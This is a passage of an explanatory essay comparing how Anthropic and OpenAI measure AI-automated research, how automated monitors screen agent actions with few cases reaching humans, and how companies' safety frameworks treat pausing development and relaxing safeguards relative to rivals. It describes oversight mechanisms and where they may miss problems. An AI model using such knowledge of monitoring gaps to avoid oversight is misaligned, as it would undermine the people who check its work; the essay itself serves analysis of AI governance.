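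Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's is a share of its measured research work, while OpenAI's is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. Suppose a research department has 1,000 equal tasks, and agents complete 46% of the tasks they are given, without help. The agents do about 18% of the department's work on their own if they are given 400 tasks, and about 37% if they are given 800.

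The success rate can also change even if the models stay the same, because researchers may learn which tasks to do themselves. OpenAI acknowledged that this could explain part of the improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Even OpenAI's two reports are difficult to compare with each other. The September figure for running time was 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher per human workday, while Infobae gives the November figure as 5.7 per calendar day. If researchers work five days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per workday. That is more than two and a half times the September figure, although the unconverted numbers suggest a little less than double.

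Anthropic reports the number of agents instead. In August about 30,000 were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If they ran around the clock, that would be 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day. Comparing this with OpenAI would require knowing how many researchers used the platform and whether agents waiting for results counted as working.

The figures on safety aren't comparable either. Anthropic reported that in one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. TechRadar reports that documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September. The first figure is a share of computing power and the second is growth in staff activity, so they don't show which company does more. Anthropic also pointed out that some safety research needs people more than computing power.

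Its oversight figures are more useful because they show that people do little of the checking. An automated monitor reviewed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reached a person. The low share could mean that the automated review works well or that it misses a lot, and a competitor that sends a much higher share to people might just have a worse filter.

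Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on AI to help judge the work of AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledged this as a risk, along with the lack of a standard method. If Claude rates its own work more favorably than OpenAI's classifier rates the work of OpenAI's agents, part of the difference between the companies' results will come from how the work was judged.

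There is also no agreed way to turn such figures into a rate of progress. Anthropic argued that its staff's productivity would have to rise about ten times more than it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, reading Anthropic's estimate as implying a speed-up of roughly 40 times. The post's author guesses that researchers working about 5 times as fast would be enough. METR used the growth of a benchmark index to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI's internal version of a similar index rose at a rate of 16.4 points a year after August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR's ratio of two growth rates can't be compared with OpenAI's growth rate in points without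 the underlying scores.

The companies share some vocabulary. Anthropic's automation scale and OpenAI's list of research activities both come from Epoch AI, which should make it easier to agree on a common measure later. For now, each company can track its own progress if it keeps its method the same, and outsiders can learn more from those trends than from ranking the companies.

### When a company would stop

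A promise to halt development could hurt a company more than any other part of its safety framework. METR found that eight companies had set conditions for halting. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on this commitment and gave none more than 50%, and eight got 25% or less. xAI, one of the four with the highest score, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

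Anthropic, another of the four, said in the May 2025 version of its policy that it would pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

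This was a large change, but the old promise had an exception too. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause in which Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. OpenAI's framework also lets the company judge its safeguards relative to what competitors do. Meta's threshold has a similar effect because it applies to models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model isn't unique if a rival's can already do the same.

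There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, a strict filter on Claude will stop few determined attackers and will annoy legitimate users.

The clause becomes a problem when several companies have it. If three companies' filters stop 99%, 95% and 90% of dangerous requests, and each company may match the weakest, all three could end up at 90%. If a fourth company then releases a similar model with a filter that stops only half, the others could lower theirs to that level too. Their practices would become more alike as they weakened. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening. A company that wants to relax an expensive safeguard also has a reason to judge its rivals' safeguards harshly.

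OpenAI showed in 2026 that a company can still stop some work when it is worried. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, in response to the Hugging Face attack rather than a test score. On 7 August it imposed further restrictions on Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, so its framework influenced its actions before the company was certain.

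The pause reduced research as a whole less than the word suggests. OpenAI's September report shows that in the week after the August restrictions, computing power allocated to models in Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. OpenAI had good reason to keep using its chips, and some of the other work may have been less dangerous. But two companies could both announce a pause even if one cut its total training and the other mostly moved its training to different models.

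### Why the documents look alike

The Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks, are the most obvious explanation for the shared headings. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, and by December 2025 there were twelve. All twelve publishers had signed the commitments, while Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed them nor published a framework. This fits the idea that the commitments made a difference, though companies that already planned to write a framework may have been the most willing to sign. Signing wasn't enough on its own, since Stelling and colleagues list six signatories that hadn't published a framework, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

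Outside evaluators influenced the documents even earlier. METR proposed the concept in 2023, before any company had a framework for others to imitate. SaferAI, which grades frameworks, had a more direct influence when it helped G42 write one. G42 has one of the highest governance scores, which may reflect good advice, familiarity with what the graders were looking for, or both.

Legal requirements came too late to explain the first safety frameworks, but they have already led to new documents. In December 2025, less than three months after California's SB 53 became law, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues graded the company's voluntary policy instead because they considered it more comprehensive. If other companies also write separate documents for regulators and the public, the ones for regulators will probably become similar faster because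 they have to meet the same statutory requirements.

People who change jobs presumably carry methods with them, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. The two companies still have different thresholds, though, and neither METR nor Stelling and colleagues traced who drafted which clause, so it is unknown how much staff moves have made companies' practices more similar.

The remaining possible explanation is disclosure, since companies can read each other's frameworks and their staff probably do. OpenAI said it published its September figures partly to "encourage a norm of public disclosure". Anthropic published its figures so soon afterwards that it probably didn't design its index in response. More likely, both companies were reacting to the same worries about automated research and already had Epoch AI's methods available.

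METR's and SaferAI's comparisons don't isolate the effect of disclosure, because both examine what companies wrote without a comparable group of companies that could not see their rivals' policies. The frameworks became public in the same period that the Seoul commitments took effect and evaluators were giving advice, so the counts alone can't separate these causes. The commitments and METR's original template seem sufficient to explain why the headings match. Disclosure would better explain similar details, but companies still differ most in the details.
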